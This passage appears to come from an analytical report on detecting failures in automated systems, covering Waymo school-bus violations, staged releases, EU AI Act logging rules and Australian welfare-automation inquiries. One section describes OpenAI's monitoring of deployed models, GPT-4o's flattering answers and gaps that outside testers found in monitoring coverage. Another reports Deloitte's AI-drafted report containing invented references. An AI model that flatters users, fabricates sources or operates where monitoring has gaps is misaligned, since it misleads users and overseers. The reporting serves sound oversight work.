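| 30 October | A safety committee decides to release a repair without waiting for the next regular update |
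| 5–17 November | The repair reaches all affected cars |
| 2 December | A safety board decides on a recall |

By this account, the engineers found the cause within about six weeks of the first event by monitoring a rate, much as the benefit agency would monitor its appeals. Regulators and schools knew less. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from Topka (2025), shows that on 24 November, a week after Waymo had finished the repair, NHTSA was still asking the company whether it had made one.

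Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and said the fault had caused no collisions. The district's count of violations began in August, before the release had reached most cars, so any violations in the first weeks of term may have had another cause.

The violations continued after the repair. Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving* describes a 1 December video in which a Waymo car passed a bus that had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. The district had documented 23 incidents by late January (Education Week, 2026).

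On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the incident from video and other records. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

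The November repair stopped the software from giving priority to keeping out of the way, but it could not prevent a person from giving the car a wrong answer. Without a record of the question and the reply, this incident would have looked like the earlier ones, and engineers might have gone back to the software that predicts other drivers' intentions. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

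Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning." A fleet changes only when its owner changes the software or the instructions to its staff. The district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that the November update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

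The citation counts can't settle that claim, because human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. NewsNation reports that the district had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August 2025, compared with Waymo's 19. A fair comparison needs a rate of violations per encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure that a bus camera can't supply.

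On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall repair was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA said most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the repair. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) adds that NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding that the repair failed.

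"Most" is hard to interpret without the total. The faulty release had been in general use for only about two months when Waymo repaired it, so the period after the repair may be much longer. Schools were also watching more closely by then. The rate per encounter may therefore have fallen even if most incidents came later. Still, the repair didn't end the behaviour. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, and a citation depends on somebody recording the violation.

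Regulators learn of a crash much faster. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and, five days later, filed the report required by a standing federal order. The order covers crashes, so a company need not report a car that drives past a bus without touching anyone. Those near misses were the earlier warning, and the regulator learned of them from a news story.

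### Releasing in stages and running in parallel

Developers can limit the harm from a fault they haven't found by releasing the new version to a small share of users or cases first, then extending it if nothing goes wrong. If the benefit agency used its faulty update for only 5% of claims, it would make 200 decisions a week with the update and wrong four people instead of 80.

The small stage also makes the fault harder to see. Among 200 decisions, claimants normally get two overturned, and the control limit is a little above six. If all four wronged people appeal and win, the expected count is six, so the alarm probably won't go off. If only one in ten appeals, the count will barely rise. To learn from a small stage, an agency has to examine its cases more closely, perhaps by having caseworkers read all 200 decisions.

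A stage also reveals only what happens during it. Driverless cars that try out new software in July will meet few school buses.

OpenAI began with limited internal use of a model designed to work on one task for a long time. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), this use revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests. Staff encountered the problems before any customer did, but they may not use a model the way customers will.

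In parallel running, the new system decides the same cases as the old one, but only the old system's decisions take effect. Staff compare the two sets of outputs and investigate the differences. If the benefit agency runs its update this way for a week, the 80 wrong decisions will appear as 80 disagreements with the old program, regardless of how many of those claimants would have appealed. At ten minutes each, a caseworker could review them in two days, and nobody would have lost a payment because of the errors.

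Running an old system beside its replacement and comparing their decisions misses errors that both make, such as counting a hospital stay as absence. If the update implements a new law, thousands of decisions may rightly differ, and the wrong ones will be hard to pick out. The comparison is impossible for a completely new service because there is no old system to run beside it.

Parallel running also doesn't show the consequences of a decision. A claimant can't complain about a letter the agency never sent. If new driving software would pass a bus while the current software keeps the car still, engineers can see that the two differ, but not how the bus driver or the children would have reacted. For these reasons, an agency might run the new program in parallel first and then release it in stages.

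### Watching language models at work

Complaints about a chatbot often appear in the conversation, when a user writes that the answer is wrong or asks the same thing again. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to read these replies, detect that something has gone wrong and work out what it was. The approach doesn't need a list of faults to look for, so it may find some that nobody thought to test for. Like the appeals chart, it relies on people who notice and object, so it could miss faults that please users. For example, users would often have thanked GPT-4o for its flattering answers in April 2025.

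Developers can't wait for a user to object when agents act on a company's own systems, so OpenAI uses automated monitoring to watch its models' work inside the company. Two outside researchers, from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, tested that monitoring for three weeks in 2026 and found gaps, including that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. In October 2026, OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors all such runs and all evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

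Wider coverage removes blind spots like the one in GEMS, where the log didn't record the decisive event. It doesn't show how often the monitor detects misbehaviour in the data it receives. A company can measure that only on misbehaviour it already knows about, such as examples it has planted.

### What European law will require

Waymo chose to watch for cars passing school buses, and Humboldt's volunteers chose to scan the ballots. But the European Union's AI Act will require some record-keeping and monitoring for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit.

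Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers, which develop or market a system, and deployers, which use it, must keep the logs under their control for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces. For other high-risk systems, it doesn't specify whether a log must include intermediate values or the reason for an output.

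The six-month minimum for keeping records can be too short. In the invented benefit case, a social worker complained in April, and a manager accepted that there was a problem in November. By then, an agency that kept records only for the minimum period would have deleted those of the first wrong decisions.

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must generally report within 15 days of learning of an incident, but within ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A near miss that harms nobody and breaches nobody's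 rights doesn't count, so incidents like those involving the school buses could again go unreported.

Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU put an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, into force (summarised by Cooley). The obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* attributes the delay to the technical standards and guidance companies need not being ready.

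The duties in Articles 72 and 73, monitoring after sale and incident reporting, will probably begin to matter in practice on the same dates as the postponed logging duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Those sections contain the logging duties, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. However, the two articles concern only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed.

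The Act may not cover the program that stops a patient's payment after 28 days, because its recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. In that case, the patient has to rely on whatever records the agency decides to keep. The logging and reporting duties would apply from December 2027 if the agency instead used a model trained on past decisions to do the same job.

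## What official inquiries show about when the warnings came

Logs and complaints show what a system did to people, but seldom what the people in charge knew at the time. That evidence is in emails, draft legal advice and minutes of meetings. Courts and official inquiries can often obtain these papers, and so can often establish all four dates in a gap's history, from its introduction to the day the behaviour stopped. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework is an unusually clear case, because the software stayed the same after the law changed on a known date.

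### From "must" to "may"

Unemployed Australians on income support usually have to agree to a job plan, apply for jobs and attend appointments. Since July 2018 the framework has set the penalties for people who don't. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the rules and the computer system. Another agency, Services Australia, pays the benefits and decides on financial penalties. Private employment agencies report most of the missed obligations.

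Someone who misses obligations without a valid reason collects demerits. After five demerits and two reviews of whether they can meet their requirements, they may enter the "penalty zone". There, the first failure costs a week's payment and the second two weeks'. A third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) notes that people on the main unemployment payment are already below the poverty line.

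Until 8 April 2022, the law said that an official "must" reduce or cancel the payment of a person who had persistently failed to meet obligations and had no reasonable excuse. An Act that took effect that day changed "must" to "may". Officials now had to consider whether there was an excuse and, if there wasn't, whether a penalty was appropriate. The memorandum that accompanied the bill gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

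The software had no step for the decision that the new law required. An official at Services Australia considered the job seeker's excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded a failure. The system cancelled the payment as soon as the official recorded a third failure. An official was involved in every case, but nobody made the required decision. By July 2024, 964 people had lost their payments in this way.

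The Ombudsman's view that the cancellations were unlawful is an opinion, not a court ruling. He notes that Australian courts have not settled whether a person, rather than a program, must exercise every discretion in a statute. But neither exercised the discretion in these cancellations, and DEWR accepted all his recommendations.

### The question Services Australia asked

In April 2021, a month before the bill reached Parliament, DEWR sent a draft to Services Australia. In the covering email, DEWR described the change from "must" to "may" as adding flexibility, and said it did not want to change how policies or processes worked at that stage. Services Australia asked for more detail about the removal of "must" so that it could confirm the impact. It said a meeting about this and its other questions was "critically important".

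DEWR and Services Australia met on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that the bill was meant to support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia raised no further concerns. It later had no record to show the Commonwealth Ombudsman how it had reached the view that there were no impacts.

DEWR seems to have believed what it wrote. In February 2025 it still described the amendment's purpose as "to better reflect existing practice and procedures", and that belief is why nobody had changed the software. Yet the amendment gave officials broad discretion. The bill's memorandum was inconsistent, stating that no change in practice was expected but also that officials should be free not to cancel when a penalty was inappropriate.

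DEWR's policy team and its lawyers had also misunderstood each other. The policy team thought the lawyers knew how the automated cancellations worked, and the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording implied. The lawyers said afterwards that the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions". In Jackson and Zave's formula, the facts about the world (W) should have included that recording a third failure triggers a cancellation. The policy team knew this but didn't tell the lawyers.

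The software did what the policy team wanted, so by that standard the mistake was in the statute. But an agency has to obey the law that Parliament passed, and the software broke that law from the first day, so the cancellations reveal a gap whatever the team intended. The confusion between intent and law also explains why the first sign led nowhere. When Services Australia asked what the change would do, DEWR replied with the policy's intent.

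### Why the checks found nothing

DEWR tested each new release of the software against its business rules, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman could not confirm that the tests also checked the software against the law. Tests that took their expected answers from the business rules would have passed both before and after April 2022. This is the oracle problem, which also affects French tax software. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions without a basis in legislation, but its staff assumed that the automated cancellations were lawful, so the check was unlikely to catch them.

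The live records probably contained no warning either. The software kept behaving as before, so a control chart would have shown no jump. The cancellations were also rare, at about 36 a month among more than 600,000 people with obligations. Someone who appealed would probably have argued about the excuse, because few job seekers could have known that the official now had a choice.

In September 2023, outside lawyers noticed the problem while advising DEWR on a separate issue. Anyone could have found it by comparing the new section of the Act with a description of the cancellation process, and DEWR had both from April 2022.

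### Ten months between recognition and the pause

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | Services Australia queries the removal of "must" |
| 8 April 2022 | The new law takes effect |
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem with DEWR |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft legal advice |
| 4 July 2024 | DEWR's secretary pauses the cancellations, without a public announcement |
| September 2024 | The lawyers complete their advice |
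| 27 November 2024 | DEWR briefs the Ombudsman's office |
| 26 February 2025 | The secretary tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |
| 5 June 2025 | DEWR begins contacting them |

DEWR took almost six weeks to formally request advice. The Commonwealth Ombudsman leaves open whether it should have paused the cancellations in September 2023, when it knew only of a risk. He concludes that it should have paused them in March 2024, and that it passed the risk to job seekers instead of bearing it. If the cancellations were spread evenly over the 27 months, about 350 of them came after the lawyers' warning and about 130 after the draft advice. A mistaken pause would also have been easier to correct than a mistaken cancellation. If the lawyers had turned out to be wrong, some people would have kept a payment for a few months too long.

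DEWR gave the public a different account. On 28 November 2024 it published a note saying that in July 2024 "it appeared" that cancellations might be incorrect, and that it had "immediately stopped" them. The trade publication Information Age later dated the discovery to July 2024. DEWR had briefed the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), a welfare body, on 27 November. According to ACOSS's letter to the minister, *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), DEWR said at the briefing that it had paused the cancellations because of legal advice. The public learned of the ten-month delay only when the Ombudsman published his timeline.

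### Deloitte's review and its invented references

DEWR hired the consulting firm Deloitte to examine the whole system between December 2024 and June 2025. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) concludes that nobody could assure the integrity of the system's decisions. Deloitte could not trace the business rules to the law. It also found that programmers had repeatedly bypassed the rules engine with hard-coded fixes, which left thousands of lines of duplicated and conflicting code.

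Deloitte examined three incidents that DEWR had called "IT defects", which together affected at least 1,326 people. In two of them, the code did what its designers had specified in 2018, but the designers had mistranslated the policy. Deloitte says this made it more confident that the system was technically stable but less confident in the rules. Staff caused the third incident while repairing one of the others.

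When these errors were discovered depends on whose knowledge counts. Deloitte writes that the earliest defects went undetected from 2018 until July 2023. But according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, DEWR's IT staff had identified one of them in April 2020 and another in June 2021. In July 2023 DEWR's assurance work uncovered the wrongful penalties they had caused, and the repairs followed within about two months. Some people at DEWR had therefore known of an error in the code for three years while job seekers were still being wrongly penalised because of it.

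Deloitte's full report, dated July 2025, contained serious errors of its own. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book that doesn't exist (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). The report also cited non-existent papers and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. A corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI system. Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its A$440,000 fee (Newsday, 2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026 to make further corrections (DEWR, 2025, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*).

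Deloitte maintains that the errors didn't affect its findings. Its account of the code rests on interviews and internal documents that outsiders can't see, so readers have to rely on Deloitte, which had failed to check its own references. The finding about the missing discretion is better supported, because the Ombudsman investigated it separately. DEWR also accepts that the law and policies were not properly translated into the system.

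### Would the discretion have mattered?

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (December 2025) suggests that the gap had a substantial practical effect as well as being a legal fault. DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations, some of which affected the same person more than once, and decided to compensate only job seekers who would have kept their payments if an official had used the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended 651 compensation payments, averaging about A$1,440. By DEWR's own reckoning, then, a lawful decision would have saved the payment in about two-thirds of cases.

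First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

The Ombudsman considers the compensation process unfair. People who wanted to dispute a refusal, or to claim for other losses such as penalties on missed bills, had to find records from up to three years earlier, even though the agencies had made the error. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia was still sending letters that threatened cancellation.

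The same report gives some evidence that considering cases individually changes outcomes. Employment agencies reported 18,170 failures by people in the penalty zone between April 2022 and July 2024, and Services Australia rejected 27% of these reports after speaking to the job seeker. Common reasons for rejection were illness and confusion about the requirement. Officials could correct a wrong report, but the process gave them no opportunity to spare someone the penalty once they had rejected that person's excuse.

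### The wrong 28 days

In September 2024 DEWR found another gap in the same system. People with suspended payments must "reconnect" with their employment service, for example by attending the appointment they missed. The law gives them four weeks from the day they are told to reconnect. The software counted 28 days from an earlier notice about the original failure, so people had two days less than the law allows. According to DEWR's *Payment cancellation decisions for not meeting a ‘reconnection requirement’ within 4 weeks*, the error dated from December 2020, and staff discovered it while making changes to the system.

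DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September 2024, soon after finding the error. But Deloitte reports that 45 more people lost their payments after the pause because of mistakes in DEWR's internal processes. An instruction to stop an automated system has to be implemented and tested like any other change.

This gap may have affected far more people than the first. Antipoverty Centre's *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (2026) reports more than 80,000 cancellations under these rules in a single year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites an analysis in The Guardian that put the number of people whose payments were cancelled illegally at more than 300,000. Many of them might have lost the payment two days later anyway, so probably far fewer would have kept it.

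DEWR resumed the reconnection cancellations on 26 October 2026, after correcting the dates and the notices. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that welfare groups had urged the government not to resume them because they considered the legal questions unresolved. The cancellations for persistent failures remain paused. In an August 2026 statement, *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, DEWR's secretary, Duggan, said he expected them to return in early 2027 with people involved in key decisions. Parliament had also ordered DEWR in the 2022 Act to adopt a set of safeguards for digital services, but more than four years later DEWR still had only a draft.

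### Robodebt

Robodebt was an earlier Australian scheme for recovering benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the scheme often divided the yearly income in tax records by 26 instead. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work and nothing in the 13 fortnights they spent on benefits. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight and had concealed the A$13,000 earned while on benefits.

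The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the first warning to late 2014, when government lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal to cabinet nevertheless stated that no change in the law was needed, and the scheme began in July 2015.

More warnings came from March 2017, when members of an administrative tribunal began ruling that debts based on averaging had no legal basis. The government didn't appeal against those rulings, so no higher court considered the question. In August 2018 a law firm reached the same conclusion in draft advice, which officials never asked it to finish. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case. The Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful claims at about A$1.76 billion against some 433,000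 people.

### Horizon

The British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system, in its branches from 1999. Horizon sometimes showed that a branch held less money than it should have, and some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. The Post Office generally required the branch manager to make up the difference, and it prosecuted hundreds of managers for offences such as theft and false accounting.

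Evidence to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry shows that during trials of the Horizon system in 1999, the Post Office and its supplier, which later became part of Fujitsu, were already arguing about accounts that did not balance. Fujitsu staff recorded more bugs over the following years. In July 2013, a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for the prosecution had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of.

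The Post Office had ended its own prosecutions by 2015 but continued to defend its Horizon system in court. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. In July 2025, in the first volume of the inquiry's report, its chair Sir Wyn Williams concluded that Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors.

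### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using an automated system called MiDAS in October 2013. If an employer's records didn't match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. Certain answers, or no answer within ten days, led to an automatic finding of fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefit and pay a penalty of up to four times that amount.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised the claimants' allegations that the questionnaires went to online accounts many people no longer checked. The claimants also alleged that MiDAS, Michigan's system, spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so that someone who had worked for only part of that time appeared to have hidden income. The same mistake was later behind Robodebt.

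Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency ended fully automated fraud findings that August. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 93% were wrong. Rechecking just ten findings in the first month would have exposed an error rate that high, because about nine would have been wrong.

### The Medicaid renewals

Medicaid is public health insurance for Americans with low incomes, and the states run it under federal rules. When someone's coverage is due for renewal, the state must first try to renew it from data it already has. The rules require a separate decision for each person, because children qualify at higher family incomes than adults do.

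Many states' systems instead assessed the household as a unit. Suppose a mother earned too much to qualify herself, but her two children still qualified. The system could not renew all three, so it sent the family a form. If the mother didn't return it, the children lost their insurance too, although the state's data already showed that they qualified.

During the pandemic, states that accepted extra federal money could not remove most people from Medicaid, so the fault did little harm. Removals resumed in April 2023. On 30 August the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge, told every state to check its system within two weeks. On 21 September CMS announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had the fault, and that nearly 500,000 people would regain coverage. The affected states had to pause the wrongful removals until they could prevent them.

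### What blocked action

| Case | Gap introduced | First sign | Recognised by someone responsible | Behaviour stopped | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Compliance Framework | April 2022 | April 2021, in Services Australia's query | September 2023 | July 2024 | No recognition, then a slow response |
| Robodebt | July 2015 | Late 2014, in legal advice | Late 2014, by some officials | November 2019 | No response |
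| Horizon | From 1999 | 1999, in trial accounts | 2013 at the latest | Prosecutions by 2015, denial in December 2019 | No response |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Probably within months, in disputed findings | 2015 at the latest | August 2015 | No recognition |
| Medicaid renewals | Varied by state | From April 2023 in live records, earlier in the code | August 2023 | From September 2023 | No recognition |

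All five gaps were detectable before the end. The Medicaid fault was the hardest to detect, because its effects hardly appeared in live records before April 2023, but a tester could have found it earlier with one made-up family in which only the children qualified.

Better testing would have helped most with MiDAS and Medicaid, where nobody responsible seems to have known how often the systems were wrong. It would probably have done little about Robodebt after 2014 or Horizon after 2013, because officials and managers already had written advice and were not acting on it.

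Money and reputation help explain those two delays. The Australian government had counted on the savings from Robodebt, and the Post Office had past convictions to defend. But DEWR had much less to lose by pausing a few dozen cancellations a month, and it still took almost ten months because it was waiting for a firm legal answer while the software kept applying the old one.

The Medicaid response was the quickest, taking about three weeks from the federal letter to the announcement that people would regain coverage. CMS could give orders to the states and had not built their systems, so it had less reason to defend them. Britain's tax authority also stopped opening child benefit enquiries within weeks of recognising the problem, although the scheme was its own. Being independent of the system may speed up a response, but five cases are too few to show by how much.

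### Would the warnings have stood out at the time?

Anyone who fills in such a table knows how each case ended. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of this knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those who were not told the result gave a British victory a chance of about 34%, compared with about 57% among those told that the British had won. Participants told of a different outcome gave that outcome a higher probability instead.

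Knowing the outcome also changed which details in the account people thought important. In another experiment, Fischhoff asked participants to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have foreseen. So an investigator can't remove the effect just by trying to be fair.

A better safeguard is to ask what people wrote before the outcome was known. The Robodebt warning is strong by that standard, because lawyers whose job was to assess the proposal had identified the legal problem that later brought the scheme down. The 2013 advice on Horizon is also strong. The disputed accounts of 1999 are weaker, because most large computer systems have faults during trials, including those that later work well.

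Services Australia's query falls in between. The words "critically important" were written in April 2021, not added in hindsight. But they referred to several questions about a large bill, and the email did not say that the software would break the law. A reader that week could reasonably have taken it for routine consultation.

It also helps to ask whether a routine check could have picked out the sign without hindsight. A department could require staff to trace every change from "must" to "may" through the software before a new law takes effect. That check would have caught the Australian gap, whether or not anyone had found the email alarming. Rechecking a small random sample of automated fraud findings would have exposed MiDAS. It is harder to think of a routine check that would have flagged the 1999 Horizon faults without also flagging many sound systems.

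### The warnings that no inquiry examines

Inquiries investigate failures. There is no inquiry when an official asks about a change from "must" to "may" and a programmer corrects the software the next week, or when the official's concern turns out to be mistaken. The five cases therefore can't show how often agencies ignore warnings or how often warnings are right.

A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a government makes 1,000 changes to benefit law, and ten cause serious failures. Officials had queried eight of those ten in writing, so inquiries find that warnings preceded 80% of the failures. If officials had also queried 200 of the 990 harmless changes, only eight of the 208 queries, or about 4%, pointed to a real problem, and a manager who dismissed every query would have been right 96% of the time.

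Dismissing these warnings could still be a bad policy, depending on how much work it takes to check them. If each check takes half a day, all 208 take 104 working days, which is little compared with eight serious failures. In the Australian case, someone only had to ask what the system did after an official recorded a third failure. Stopping the rollout of Horizon in 1999 would have cost far more, so it would have needed stronger evidence.

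Records of the Australian system include an example of the kind of gap that usually escapes attention. In May 2024, DEWR staff compared the business rules with the software and found that some people were entering the penalty zone before Services Australia had finished assessing whether they could meet their requirements. The error had affected 88 people since 2018, and DEWR fixed it within about six weeks. It appears in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's timeline only because he was investigating something else. To learn how often warnings are right, an agency would have to record every query about a new rule when it arrives, including those that lead to nothing, and count years later how many were right.
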